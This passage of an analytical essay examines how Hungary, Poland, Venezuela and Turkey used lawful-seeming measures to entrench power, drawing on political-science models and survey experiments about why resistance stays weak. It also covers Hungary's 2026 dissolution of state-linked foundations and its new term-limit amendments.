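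In August 2026 the Constitutional Court refused to examine these arguments, citing the ban Fidesz had imposed in 2013 on reviewing an amendment's content. Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed, according to Világgazdaság's *Itt az indoklás* (2026). The court's president, Péter Polt, dissented because he thought the judges should first have decided whether the clause was a constitutional amendment at all, since its main purpose might be to settle the situation of particular institutions. Mandiner's *Elutasította a Fidesz-KDNP kekvás indítványát az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports that the other dissenter, Tünde Handó, similarly argued that checking whether a provision is a real legal norm differs from reviewing its content.

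The dissenters' concern is reasonable. If parliament can call any decision a constitutional amendment, it can take property from a named opponent and leave him no court to appeal to. The majority answered that a court deciding what counts as constitutional would be overruling the body with the power to amend the constitution.

The court split off Fidesz's challenge to the statute implementing the amendment. Origo's *Az Alkotmánybíróság döntött a kekvák ügyében, de Sulyok Tamásról még nem* (2026) linked the statute to €16.4 billion in frozen EU funds and noted that, if the court annulled it, parliament would have little time to pass a replacement before a 31 August deadline.

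### What happened to the foundations

The government dealt first with the foundations that did not run universities. In July it named 16 to close and appointed commissioners to settle their affairs. Budapest's regional court struck 14 foundations off its register and published the decisions on 31 August. Founders from outside the state could have asked for their foundations to continue under ordinary foundation rules, but Portfolio's *Megszűntek a kekvák, 40 cégben szerezhet részesedést az állam* (2026) reports that none of the 14 applied.

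Grica's *Megszűnik 16 alapítvány* (2026) reports that property with a book value of 1,284 billion forints (about €3.6 billion) returned to the state. Three foundations had managed three-quarters of it. The state also took on the foundations' debts and other obligations. 444's *Fővárosi Törvényszék* (2026) reports that in September the court was still registering the state in place of the foundations as the owner of shares in about 40 companies, and that the commissioner had until 31 October to finish the settlement.

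The university foundations have until 1 August 2027. CMS's *Hungary strengthens transparency and anti-corruption in bid for EU funds* (2026) explains that the government holds the founder's rights in the meantime. Trustees must win their seats in an open competition and can serve at most two four-year terms. The foundations must also list data in a central public register. Justice Minister Márta Görög has promised laws to restore the universities' autonomy, according to Portfolio's *Az igazságügyi miniszter elárulta, hogyan kerülhet vissza az államhoz* (2026). Until parliament passes those laws, the universities depend on the government more directly than they did under the old boards.

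### KESMA and state advertising

Orbán's allies also used a foundation to hold media companies. The Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA) owns the publisher Mediaworks. Newstream's *To, co drželo Orbána u moci 16 let, se zhroutilo*, which draws on Bloomberg, says Orbán helped create the foundation in 2018 and Mediaworks relied partly on state advertising. Mediaworks' outlets include the daily *Magyar Nemzet*, the television channel Hír TV, the news site Origo, the business paper *Világgazdaság* and many county newspapers, according to 444's *Hivatalosan is bejelentette a leépítéseket a Mediaworks* (2026).

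State advertising is a convenient way to reward a friendly newspaper owner because each purchase is an ordinary contract. Governments have good reasons to advertise, and a newspaper that gets no state advertisements usually had no right to them. The government can also stop paying an owner who changes sides.

State money could reach Mediaworks even through an opposition paper. The left-wing daily *Népszava* ran government advertisements but relied on Mediaworks companies for printing and distribution. Its editors say these companies charged conspicuously high prices, which the advertising income helped pay. When the advertisements stopped in 2026, the paper fell behind on its bills and Mediaworks stopped printing it, according to mfor.hu's *Hamar padlót fogott a propaganda, de a java még hátravan*. This is the editors' account, but it shows how a company that controls printing presses can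 gain power over a competitor without owning it.

Within two months of the April election, Mediaworks had closed or suspended several titles, and Newstream cites a report that about 400 journalists would lose their jobs. Magyar had predicted in 2024 that the pro-government media would collapse as soon as state support ended. The company blamed changing reading habits. This is partly credible because much of Hungary's printed press is struggling, but the largest independent online outlets had an excellent 2025. Mediaworks lost 14 billion forints in 2025, while Orbán was still in office and even though its revenue rose to 57.9 billion, so the end of state advertising cannot explain all its problems.

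Public procurement can work the same way. A ministry that awards a building contract to a newspaper owner's construction company gives him a reason to keep the newspaper friendly to the government, even if the paper loses money. Such a motive is hard to prove because the company may have made the best bid. The 2021 list of trustees describes one board member of an art university as a businessman with a long history of success in public tenders. This shows that contractors and trustees overlapped in at least one case, but not that anyone received a contract as a reward.

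The foundations depended less on the government than the media company did. Well-endowed foundations could have survived for years under a hostile government, and Tisza needed a constitutional majority to dissolve them. Mediaworks kept its owner and its legal rights, but a new government could weaken it by not buying advertisements.

### Who controls an asset and who appears to own it

Private law often separates control from visible ownership, usually for good reasons. Arato's *The legal institutions of asset preservation and asset transfer in Hungary* gives the example of a family business whose founder places all its shares with a trustee. The trustee becomes the registered owner but must manage the shares for the beneficiary, on terms the founder set. Anyone who looks up the company finds the trustee's name, which may reveal little about who benefits or who set the terms.

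Adding companies and foundations makes control harder to trace. The news site Infostart disclosed in July 2026 that an MCC subsidiary was the majority owner of its publisher, Inforádio. To find out who had influence over the site under Orbán, a reader would have had to trace it from the publisher to the subsidiary, then to the MCC foundation, and finally to a board chaired by a senior Fidesz politician. Governments keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, to make such searches easier. But a foundation has no shareholders, so the search ends with its trustees, and the people who chose them may have left office years earlier.

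Each link in such a chain can come from an ordinary transaction, such as a gift, a share purchase or a board appointment, and a lawyer who checked these one at a time might find nothing wrong. Control of the company at the bottom can also change without a change in its direct owner. When the state dissolved the MCC foundation, a minister in Magyar's government took over the founder's rights. Unless the subsidiary had already sold its shares, the government gained indirect control of Inforádio, while the publisher's registered owner stayed the same.

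## Why opponents cannot point to one clear violation

An opponent who checks a government's reforms one at a time often finds nothing wrong. A measure may be lawful, the government may have an innocent explanation for it, it may be too technical for most citizens to judge, or a respected democracy may have the same rule.

These obstacles often occur together, but removing one leaves the others in place. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal's 2015 ruling on its disputed seats gave opponents a clear breach to point to. But Law and Justice still had its own explanation, and citizens still had to follow an argument about when judges' terms ended.

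Lawfulness matters most in court, because judges generally cannot annul a measure unless it breaks a rule. Sometimes opponents have no new measure to challenge. Scheppele (2023), in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, describes "executive underreach", an idea she explored with the legal scholar David Pozen. A leader underreaches by letting institutions fail for lack of staff, money or enforcement. If a leader leaves twenty posts at an agency unfilled instead of abolishing it by law, opponents may have nothing to contest.

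An innocent explanation is most useful when it is partly true. Nalepa (2020), in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding*, points out that Poland had done little to examine what its judges did under communism. Parliament passed laws to vet them, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck these down, partly because communist-era law had required the collaboration that vetting would expose. The Law and Justice party could therefore present its changes to the courts as unfinished decommunisation. In 2018 President Duda told protesters that the Supreme Court still had judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law. Nalepa concludes that the reforms were consistent with the aims of both a sincere conservative and a would-be autocrat. However, decommunisation is a reason to remove judges who served the communist state, but not to refuse to publish the Tribunal's rulings.

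### Whom to believe about technical changes

Governments usually publish the details of their laws, but few people can tell what a new appointment rule will do. The rest rely on journalists, judges and election observers to explain it, and then have to decide whether to trust their warnings.

*When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (Steimer 2026) describes a model by the political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which a critic's caution can make warnings less credible. A responsible critic who fears raising a false alarm waits for strong evidence and so speaks rarely, while a critic who simply wants the leader out speaks at every opportunity. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one critic of each kind and the government takes 100 ambiguous measures. The hostile critic attacks all 100 and the responsible one warns about 40,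 so 29 percent of the warnings come from the responsible critic. If that critic becomes more careful and warns about only 10, the share falls to 9 percent. The responsible critic's warnings are now better supported, but a citizen who hears a warning has more reason to suspect a witch-hunt. Gulotty and Luo call this the "fake news effect".

Opposition parties have an even more obvious motive to exaggerate, because they may take office if the government falls. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews a model in which citizens who are more willing to mobilise can make democracy less stable. The opposition is then tempted to raise false alarms, and a leader who expects an alarm whatever he does has less reason to hold back.

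### The Frankenstate

Scheppele uses the word "Frankenstate" for a state that a government stitches together from rules borrowed from respected democracies. Each rule worked acceptably in the country it came from, but the resulting state does not behave like any of those countries.

Her example combines an American practice with a German one. American politicians gerrymander, drawing district boundaries to favour their own party. But each state draws its own map, so no party draws the whole country's, and districts within a state must have nearly equal populations. Courts also limit gerrymandering, though less since 2019, when the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot hear complaints that a map is too partisan.

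According to Scheppele, Germany lets a district's size differ from the average by up to 15 percent. This does little harm because Germany distributes list seats so that each party's share of parliament matches its share of the national vote. A government that copies the unequal districts and the list seats without these limits can win an election it would otherwise have lost.

Suppose a country has 900,000 voters, two parties and nine districts:

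- The governing party draws five districts of 88,000 voters and wins each with 55 percent of the vote.
- It draws four districts of 115,000 voters and gets 30 percent in each.
- All nine districts are within 15 percent of the average size.

The party has 380,000 votes, or 42 percent, and wins five of the nine seats. Most of this advantage comes from where the district boundaries run. If the districts were equal in size and the party kept the same percentage in each, it would win the same five seats with 44 percent of the vote. With German-style lists, 42 percent of the vote would win about 42 percent of the seats, and the map would hardly matter. In Hungary, a single parliamentary majority drew the whole map, and the list seats only partly corrected the result.

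An inspector who checks institutions one at a time will miss problems caused by how their rules interact. If she asks whether any established democracy lets politicians draw district boundaries, and whether any tolerates districts of unequal size, the answer to both is yes. With ten rules, she would ask ten such questions and miss 45 possible pairs, not counting larger combinations. She would learn more by asking what restrained each rule in the country it came from, and whether the country that borrowed the rule also copied the restraint.

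The Frankenstate argument can be applied too broadly, because most constitutions contain borrowed rules and a critic could call any unfamiliar mixture monstrous. To support the charge, opponents need evidence of the rules' combined effect, such as ODIHR's calculation of how many seats winner compensation gave Fidesz in 2014. Specialists have to produce that evidence, usually from election results, and by then the government has its majority.

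### Judging each measure by itself

Judges normally decide only the case before them. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, treated Hungary's lower retirement age for judges only as age discrimination. Some legal doctrines let judges consider an act's purpose or overall result, but a court that applies none of them can review every step correctly and still miss their combined result.

Each measure in a sequence also changes what remains in place if the next one is blocked. In another model from Grillo and colleagues, a politician who could block a reform lets it pass because she might want the leader to have the extra power in some future emergency. The leader then proposes a larger reform. If she blocks that one, the first reform still stands. She can now protect less by refusing than she could have at the start, which makes it easier for the leader to ask again.

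### Guessing what a leader intends

Citizens who find nothing illegal in a reform can still ask what kind of leader would propose it. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models citizens who oppose authoritarian rule but are unsure of their government's intentions. In an earlier version of the model, which Grillo and colleagues describe, the leader is one of two types. An ideologue wants far-reaching policies and needs an institutional reform to enact them. A closet autocrat wants the same policies but also wants power for its own sake. Only the leader knows his type. He proposes a reform, and the citizens then either keep him or replace him with a challenger who will leave policy as it was.

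The size of the reform runs from 0 to 1, and a larger reform lets the leader move policy further from the status quo. Citizens want some change, so they can gain from a reform in an ideologue's hands. In an autocrat's hands the same reform also does them harm, which grows with its size. They therefore keep the leader only if the reform is below a certain limit. With the payoffs in this version, and a leader who uses all the room he gets, the limit works out as:

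**2b / (1 + p)**

Here *b* is the amount of policy change the citizens want, on the same scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the probability they assign to the leader being an autocrat. If *b* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.2, they accept a reform of up to 0.5. They tolerate more change than they want because the alternative is no change at all. If *p* rises to 0.5, the limit falls only to 0.4.

An autocrat can propose the largest reform that citizens will accept. An ideologue has reason to propose the same one, and if both do, citizens cannot tell from the reform which of them is in office. Citizens who oppose autocracy may then re-elect an autocrat and regret it. They can protect themselves by setting the limit on acceptable reforms so low that an autocrat would exceed it and reveal himself, but an honest reformer who respects that limit cannot deliver the policies they want.

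### How much a lawful reform reveals

Real reforms probably reveal something, because an aggrandizer has more reason to propose them than an ordinary reformer does. An illustrative calculation shows how little that may be. Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new leader is an aggrandizer. An aggrandizer would make a given lawful reform with probability 0.9, and an ordinary reformer would make it with probability 0.6. After seeing the reform, the citizen should revise the estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

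(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

Now suppose that an aggrandizer would commit a certain openly illegal act with probability 0.3, and an ordinary reformer with probability 0.01. The same formula gives these results:

| What the citizen has seen | Estimate that the leader is an aggrandizer |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One lawful reform | 27% |
| Five independent lawful reforms | about 65% |
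| One openly illegal act, and no reforms | 88% |

In this example, even an aggrandizer usually avoids the illegal act, but an ordinary reformer almost never commits it. The act is strong evidence because it is 30 times as likely from an aggrandizer as from an ordinary reformer. A lawful reform is only 1.5 times as likely, so the citizen would have to see nine independent lawful reforms before the estimate passed 88 percent.

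The citizen also has to remember the earlier reforms. Someone who judges each one afresh, starting from 20 percent every time, will reach 27 percent five times and never get to 65. A reviewer who considers measures one at a time has this problem even if they judge each one correctly.

The figure of 65 percent assumes that the reforms are independent, but they seldom are. A party that campaigned on changing the courts may pass five measures together as one programme. In the example, an aggrandizer passes all five with probability 0.59. If half of ordinary reformers would also pass all five, seeing the whole set raises the estimate only to about 23 percent, which is lower than the earlier estimate after a single reform. Opponents who treat each reform as independent evidence can therefore greatly overstate their case.

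The combination of measures can also be stronger evidence than their number suggests. Many ordinary reformers might change how a country chooses its judges, prosecutors or election officials. Fewer would let the current majority choose all three, because they expect to be in opposition one day. If only 2 percent of ordinary reformers would pass all five measures, the estimate rises to 88 percent, the same as after the openly illegal act. The Frankenstate argument relies on such combinations, which an honest reformer would have little reason to choose.

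### Why people do not resist together

People who have privately concluded that their leader is an aggrandizer may still do nothing. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in the 1990s that a government can often survive resistance from one group but not from several at once. Each group therefore resists only if it expects the others to join in, which requires some agreement about what counts as a breach. A constitution helps by setting limits in advance, so everyone can recognise when a government has crossed one.

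Suppose two groups each gain 10 if they resist together, and a group that resists alone loses 15. Each will resist only if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that the other will too. When soldiers close a parliament, each group can be almost certain that the other sees the danger too. When parliament changes how members of a judicial council are chosen, a group may be sure of the danger but think there is only a 50 percent chance that the other group sees it, so it doesn't resist. If the other group reasons the same way, neither resists, although both recognise the breach.

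People also start with different estimates of how likely the leader is to be an aggrandizer. Suppose a government supporter starts at 5 percent and an opponent at 50. After the five independent reforms, the supporter reaches 29 percent and the opponent 88. If they had seen the openly illegal act instead, they would reach 61 and 97 percent, and both would think the leader was probably an aggrandizer. The real gap may be wider, because partisans also interpret the same reform differently, as Polish respondents did in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?* (2026).

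Defenders of democratic institutions can split in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observes that they are ready for violent takeovers and visible transgressions but have more trouble interpreting threats that look legal and democratic, and often disagree about whether there is a threat. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard, 2021), which draws on sixteen cases, similarly describes gradual abuse as dividing and disorienting oppositions.

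The old legal forms can also mislead people about how their colleagues will behave. According to *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, a leader can keep those forms while people actually gain and lose power through favours and fear. An official who receives an improper order then has to guess whether colleagues still follow the written rules or have begun to follow the leader, even if the rules themselves have not changed.

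### Voters who see the breach and accept it

Some people would not oppose the leader even if they understood what he was doing, so giving them better information would not help. Grillo and colleagues review a model by the political scientist Milan Svolik in which informed voters see a leader's electoral manipulation clearly and dislike it, but also care about policy. Voters who strongly prefer the leader's programme to the challenger's will tolerate some manipulation to keep him in office, and a leader with many such voters can manipulate more. *Democratic hypocrisy in practice* (Stanley 2026) uses the term "democratic hypocrisy" for supporting democratic norms in the abstract while tolerating violations that help one's own side.

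Voters can make this trade without holding extreme views. In another of the models, they value democracy only because it lets them replace bad leaders. If the current leader is popular and they expect future challengers to be worse, the power to replace him is worth little to them. They keep supporting him while he tilts elections in his favour, and he may eventually become almost impossible to remove.

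The two accounts imply different strategies for an opposition. If voters are unsure of a leader's intentions, a court ruling that identifies a clear breach should reduce his support. If they already know his intentions and have accepted the trade-off, the ruling will change few votes, and the opposition may do better by moving its policies closer to what those voters want. Even then, lawful form would protect the leader from judges and foreign governments that need a breach before they can act. Nalepa found some support for both accounts in Polish survey data. Both can be true of one electorate, since a party may win votes from people who believe its explanation and from others who do not care whether it is true.

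## How lawful the takeovers were and whether legality weakened resistance

These governments broke the law quite often, which counts against the idea that their opponents had no clear breach to point to. Corrales's category of "non-use" of the law includes outright violations of Venezuela's election laws, and Poland's government refused to publish court rulings. If breaches were common and resistance was still weak, lawful form may have protected these leaders less than the literature on autocratic legalism suggests.

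### Cheating with the law

András Sajó, a Hungarian legal scholar and former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, argues that measures that looked lawful were often dishonest. In *Ruling By Cheating* (2021), he calls such governments' claims to legality an abuse of the rule of law and rejects their defence that they merely understand the rule of law differently.

*Fraud*, an essay with much the same argument, defines cheating as following a rule only to depart from it. A cheat doesn't have to say anything false. The essay's best example comes from Hungary, where Orbán's government used the war in neighbouring Ukraine to declare an emergency and change laws by decree. One decree, labelled a defence and security measure, cancelled environmental fines, including those for past pollution. The government never explained what pollution fines had to do with the war. A little earlier, the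 authorities had found a major foreign investor repeatedly breaking emission limits, and the company had allegedly threatened to stop investing. Because the government formally had an emergency and the power to issue decrees, a critic had to attack the missing link between the decree and its stated purpose. That only helps if a judge is willing to ask about the link.

Judgments from captured courts can still look normal. In *Ruling by Cheating?*, Sajó told Miljojković (2021) that judges in these systems use the same methods of interpretation as judges elsewhere. They may defer to parliament or appeal to a law's original intent, but in politically sensitive cases they pick whichever method suits the government. He concedes that respected courts also avoid awkward cases, so the difference is one of degree. Prosecutors can also use strict legality to protect the leader's friends, by insisting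 that the evidence falls short of the criminal standard.

Sajó's idea of cheating is useful, but it is too broad to settle how lawful the takeovers were, because it includes measures that broke no rule and were unfair only in their purpose or effect. *Fraud* itself separates these measures from illegal acts in Poland. It treats the new system for appointing judges as formally legal, although the aim was to appoint loyalists. But in 2016 a senior official in the prime minister's office decided, without specific legal authority, not to send the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings to the printer, and only this kind of act shows that a government relied on illegality.

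### Ranking the four cases

Judged only by breaches of this kind, Venezuela's government relied on illegality most, Poland's second most, and Hungary's least. Turkey is the hardest to place, because Erdoğan's main constitutional changes won referendums and the most serious complaints against his government concern prosecutions whose fairness is disputed.

| Country | Clearest breaches | How far the takeover depended on them |
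| --- | --- | --- |
| Venezuela | Illegal use of public funds in campaigns; a vote for the National Assembly's leadership without a quorum | Increasingly, as the ruling party lost votes |
| Poland | Refusing to swear in three lawfully elected judges and to publish the Tribunal's rulings | Substantially, until vacancies gave Law and Justice a majority on the Tribunal |
| Turkey | Disputed, because most complaints concern selective prosecution | Hard to tell |
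| Hungary | An election map that parliament failed to correct; a retirement age for judges that violated EU law | Little, because Fidesz could change most rules before acting |

The order suggests that governments broke the law when they lacked the votes to change it. Law and Justice, unlike Fidesz, could not amend the constitution. In Venezuela, Chávez won 63 percent of the vote in 2006 and 55 percent in 2012, and Maduro won only 51 percent in 2013. Corrales found that the conduct of elections deteriorated after Chávez's death. De Sa e Silva similarly describes leaders who lacked legislative support and reinterpreted existing laws in ways that kept to their letter but violated their spirit. Four countries are too few to prove the pattern, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that any of these leaders had a lasting commitment to legal methods.

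A captured court makes the ranking less certain, because it can declare a breach lawful. Luis Parra became president of Venezuela's National Assembly in a vote without a proper quorum, while the armed forces kept the sitting president, Juan Guaidó, from attending. The Constitutional Chamber upheld the vote without considering either fact. Denying facts is one of the techniques Sajó lists in *Ruling by Cheating*, along with circular reasoning and denying jurisdiction.

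Holgado and Urribarri (2024), in *The Dark Side of Legalism*, compared Argentina, Ecuador and Venezuela to find out when legal strategies succeed. They conclude that co-opting or coercing the judiciary is a key part of the process, because it creates an appearance of institutional normality that makes the government seem more legitimate. A captured court also leaves opponents with nowhere to bring a case, which would weaken them even if the court's approval persuaded nobody. A leader's success after capturing the courts is therefore not good evidence that the public believed the government was legitimate.

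### When opponents could name a breach

In Poland, identifying a legal breach did not reverse it. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2015 that three of its seats belonged to judges other than those appointed to them, but the rightful judges never took office. The protests of July 2017 achieved more. President Duda vetoed two of the three bills on the judiciary after them, but by December a new law had let the Sejm choose most members of the judicial council.

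The main difference between 2015 and 2017 was probably who could stop the government. In 2015 the remedy depended on Duda, who had sworn in the rival judges himself. The 2017 bills still needed his signature, and he was willing to refuse it. Protesters could also act before the laws took effect, and blocking a law is easier than removing judges who are already hearing cases.

Venezuela's opposition could point to many more breaches and had fewer officials to appeal to. After the presidential election of April 2013, it asked the electoral council to annul the vote or repeat it at about 5,700 voting tables. The council refused, and the Supreme Tribunal dismissed the fraud complaint. In early 2014 the opposition split over what to do next, and one faction called for street protests. About 800,000 people took part in at least 38 cities over at least three months. The government detained more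 than 3,100 people and arrested Leopoldo López, a former mayor, for inciting violence. According to Corrales, the only evidence against López was his writings in favour of a change of government, which supposedly incited the protesters "subliminally".

These protests show that resistance could be very large, but they do not show that electoral breaches caused it. University students had started the demonstrations, and the protesters also complained about food shortages, crime and the slowing economy.

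The governments that broke the law most did not always lose power soonest, which suggests that lawful form was not their main protection. Poland's government broke the law more than Hungary's and lost an election after eight years, while Hungary's lost one after sixteen. But Venezuela's government also broke the law more than Hungary's, and Chávez's movement had governed for 27 years when US forces seized Maduro and his vice-president took over. A clear breach helps opponents only if voters, judges or officials can still act on it, and Venezuela's government had taken control of the institutions that might have acted.

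### Whether voters care about the method

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of legality, which is hard to do by comparing countries because they differ in many other ways. Researchers describe the same measure to randomly chosen groups, change only how the leader carries it out, and compare the answers.

Cope and Versteeg (2022), in *Should SCOTUS Term Limits Be Imposed Through Constitutional Amendment?*, report one of the most direct tests. In the weeks before the 2020 US election, they asked a representative sample of more than 4,000 Americans about limiting Supreme Court justices to 18 years. Different groups read that this would happen in one of four ways:

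- by constitutional amendment
- by an act of Congress that moved justices to lower courts after 18 years
- by the same act, after the Supreme Court had ruled it constitutional
- by an order from Joe Biden, with federal officials arresting any justice who refused to retire

Among people who rated Biden highly, 67 percent supported term limits, compared with 40 percent of those who rated him poorly. The method mattered much less than people's opinion of Biden. His supporters liked the arrests somewhat less than the constitutional routes, but they did not significantly prefer an amendment to a statute. His critics gave much the same answers for every method, including the arrests.

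The same critics were far more hostile to court packing, which only 18 percent supported. Congress can add seats to the Supreme Court by ordinary statute, so these critics objected more to a lawful measure than to an unlawful one. Cope and Versteeg's explanation, which they did not test, is that term limits seemed fair to both sides, whereas packing would have given Biden's side control of the court.

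The wider study, Cope and Versteeg's *The Procedure of Democratic Erosion* (2024), also covered Donald Trump's suggestion that he might serve a third term. Only Trump's supporters distinguished between more lawful methods, such as an amendment or a new judicial interpretation, and less lawful ones. A leader who follows the rules can therefore expect to gain a little support from his own side and none from his opponents. Theorists of stealth usually emphasise a different effect, but this one could still matter. In Poland in 2017, for example, a president from the governing side stopped two of the bills.

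Albertus and Grossman (2021), in *The Americas*, tested something closer to autocratic legalism. In mid-2020 they surveyed about 4,400 people in each of Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Respondents imagined living in another country, where a president wanted to replace career officials with loyalists. Depending on the version, he repealed the law that protected the officials, ignored that law, or ignored an unwritten norm. Across all versions, only 11 percent supported the purge. The president's method had at best a mild influence, so repealing the law first, as an autocratic legalist would, did little to make the purge acceptable.

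A leader who uses lawful forms can also claim to be carrying out the wishes of an elected majority. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, tested that claim on 3,008 Americans in November 2024 and about 2,000 Poles the following winter. The Americans read a mock news article about a state law that gave the state's secretary of state more power to oversee and intervene in elections. The Poles read about a law that gave the government more control over public media. Both articles quoted critics as well as the governing party.

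The table compares the effect of the leader's method or justification with the effect of party loyalty. The figures for Cope and Versteeg and for Albertus and Grossman are in percentage points of support. Those for Bor and Mazepus are in points on a scale from 0 (definitely oppose) to 100 (definitely support).

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect | Gap between the leader's or party's supporters and others |
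| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cope and Versteeg, US | Amendment or ordinary statute | Not significant among Biden's supporters | 27 |
| Albertus and Grossman, US | Ignoring a norm or ignoring a law, in a purge of an environmental agency | 6.7 among the incumbent's voters, about zero among others | 14 to 23 |
| Bor and Mazepus, US | Claiming a majority's mandate or giving no reason | 0.4, not significant | 10 |
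| Bor and Mazepus, Poland | Claiming a majority's mandate or giving no reason | 2, not significant | 20 |

The 6.7-point effect was only borderline statistically significant. When the president purged prosecutors instead, whether the purge broke a norm or a law made no substantial difference, even to the incumbent's voters. In Bor and Mazepus's Polish study, claiming that the other party threatened democracy raised support by 4 points. Support shifted by 6 to 8 points among respondents who heard either justification from their own party, but did not change among those who heard it from a party they disliked.

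Other experiments had mostly similar results. Lowande and Rogowski, in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 American adults during the coronavirus pandemic and found no evidence that respondents judged policies differently when the president acted alone instead of going through the legislature. The evidence on majority mandates is more mixed. Bor and Mazepus cite earlier experiments in Britain and Spain in which a majoritarian justification did persuade people to accept limits on judicial independence.

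Measuring only support may also miss part of legality's effect. In *Exploring Citizen Assessments of Unilateral Executive Authority*, Braman varied what experts said about whether a presidential action was constitutional and found that people judge an action's desirability differently from its legitimacy. Someone might dislike a lawful measure as much as an unlawful one but feel less entitled to resist the lawful one.

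### Missing the early steps

The better experimental evidence for stealth is about timing. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, found that Americans saw actions that lay the groundwork for a power grab as substantially less threatening than the grab itself. A leader could, for example, change how the country chooses its election officials years before he needs their help. People who would have resisted the final step may have ignored the one that made it possible. But this result is about how far an action is from the harm it leads to, not whether it is legal, so an illegal preparatory step might escape notice too.

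People who recognise a violation may also disagree about what to do. Albertus and Grossman found that most respondents opposed impeaching the president over the purge. Even among people who had not voted for their own country's incumbent, support for impeachment passed 50 percent in only a few versions. Most respondents preferred to wait for an election. Waiting is reasonable in a healthy democracy, but it gives a leader time to change the election rules.

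### Rival explanations for weak resistance

The experiments most strongly support political polarisation as an explanation for weak resistance, since party loyalty almost always mattered more than the leader's method. Bor and Mazepus report that, in studies from the United States and six European countries, only a small minority of voters punished their own party's candidates for violating democratic norms. They also cite the political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan's finding that people readily call policies undemocratic when they dislike them. If partisans disagree about what counts as a violation, even a plainly illegal act may not unite them in opposition.

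Some evidence from Turkey suggests that some voters care less about how much power the executive has than about who will hold it. *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances* describes an experiment in the week before the 2018 presidential election, the first under the new presidential system. Researchers gave voters different information about Erdoğan's chances of re-election, and at least 10 percent changed their views on expanding executive power. That share was small, but the 2017 referendum that created the new powers had split 51 to 49.

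The leader's popularity explains changes that the legal form of a takeover cannot. In Hungary, Fidesz's share of the vote fell from 54 percent in 2022 to under 39 percent in 2026, although the legal system it had built was largely the same, so something else must have changed voters' minds. Fidesz's legal methods may have delayed its defeat but did not prevent it.

A divided opposition is harder to separate from legality as a cause of weak resistance. Venezuela's opposition split in 2014 over how to respond to unfair elections, so the government's conduct helped cause the division. Lawful changes can also divide opponents by leaving them unsure whether to compete, sue or protest. The timing of a split can show that division weakened resistance, but not how much legality contributed to the division.

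For people whose income is at risk, economic dependence on the state may matter more than legal form or party loyalty. Sajó told Miljojković that both the very poor and the very rich come to depend on the leader, because the state decides who receives benefits and who gets wealthy. Corrales reports that Venezuelan authorities pressured state employees and welfare recipients over how to vote, and threatened to withhold money from districts that elected opposition candidates. Between 2003 and 2012, oil revenue made up more than 30 percent of the country's economy, so the government had a lot of money to distribute.

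Dependence also has limits as an explanation. In 2021 Sajó warned that such systems become irreversible after about 15 years, when a whole generation has grown up under them, but Fidesz lost power after 16 years. Sajó also argues that governments create dependence through law, for example by writing rules about who receives public money, so dependence and legal form are not fully competing explanations.

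### Where legal form probably mattered more

All these experiments tested ordinary citizens, who can oppose a leader without naming a rule he has broken. Judges, civil servants and foreign governments often have to name one. Legal form may therefore have weakened resistance mainly by leaving them without grounds to act, an effect that surveys of voters would not detect.

Sajó's criticism of the European Union fits this explanation. He says the EU saw no problem in Hungary in 2011 and acted too late, partly because the standards it had applied for 20 years did not treat such changes as violations. But he also thinks the EU overlooked serious problems in Slovakia because the Slovak government behaved well towards Brussels, so political convenience, as well as legal uncertainty, can lead to inaction.

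Venezuela's neighbours had a financial reason not to object, whether or not they believed Chávez was acting lawfully. From 2005 he sold subsidised oil to seventeen Caribbean and Central American countries. Corrales calls the result an "alliance of tolerance", whose members were unwilling to criticise Venezuela or join sanctions against it.

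## Undoing a legal takeover with the same legal tools

If a government can dismantle democracy lawfully, then acting lawfully does not show that a government is restoring it. In 2026 the governments of Hungary and Poland both faced this problem because they had inherited captured courts and long-serving loyalists from their predecessors. Péter Magyar's Tisza party could amend Hungary's constitution alone, but Donald Tusk's coalition could not amend Poland's and also needed a hostile president to sign its laws.

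### Hungary's new term limits

The Sixteenth Amendment, which also let the state recover the foundations' assets, bars anyone who has been prime minister for a total of eight years from holding the post again. All service since 2 May 1990 counts under the official text, Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhatodik módosítása* (2026), so the ban applies to Orbán immediately. He called the amendment the "Lex Orbán", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection* (2026).

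Franco Peirone, in Verfassungsblog's *The Constitution Always Speaks in the Present* (2026), denies that the limit on a prime minister's time in office is retroactive. He argues that it leaves Orbán's past terms legally intact and counts them only to decide who may hold office in future. That is a fair answer to the charge of retroactivity, but a weaker one to the charge that the law targets one person, because parliament knew exactly whom it would exclude. Peirone also acknowledges that few parliamentary democracies have such limits. The Venice Commission has seen no justification for them, since a prime minister already depends on parliament's support. Peirone replies that modern prime ministers often dominate their parliaments, especially where, as in Hungary, there is one chamber and the election law produces strong majorities.

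The rule also applies to Magyar. A prime minister automatically loses office after eight years, which Magyar would reach in 2034 if he served without a break.

The Seventeenth Amendment set a similar limit for members of parliament. Nobody who has served 12 years or won three parliamentary elections can stand again, although current members may finish their terms. In *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, Gizińska (2026) reports that this will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from seeking re-election. Tisza is a new party, so a member who first won a seat in 2026 will not be barred from standing until 2038.

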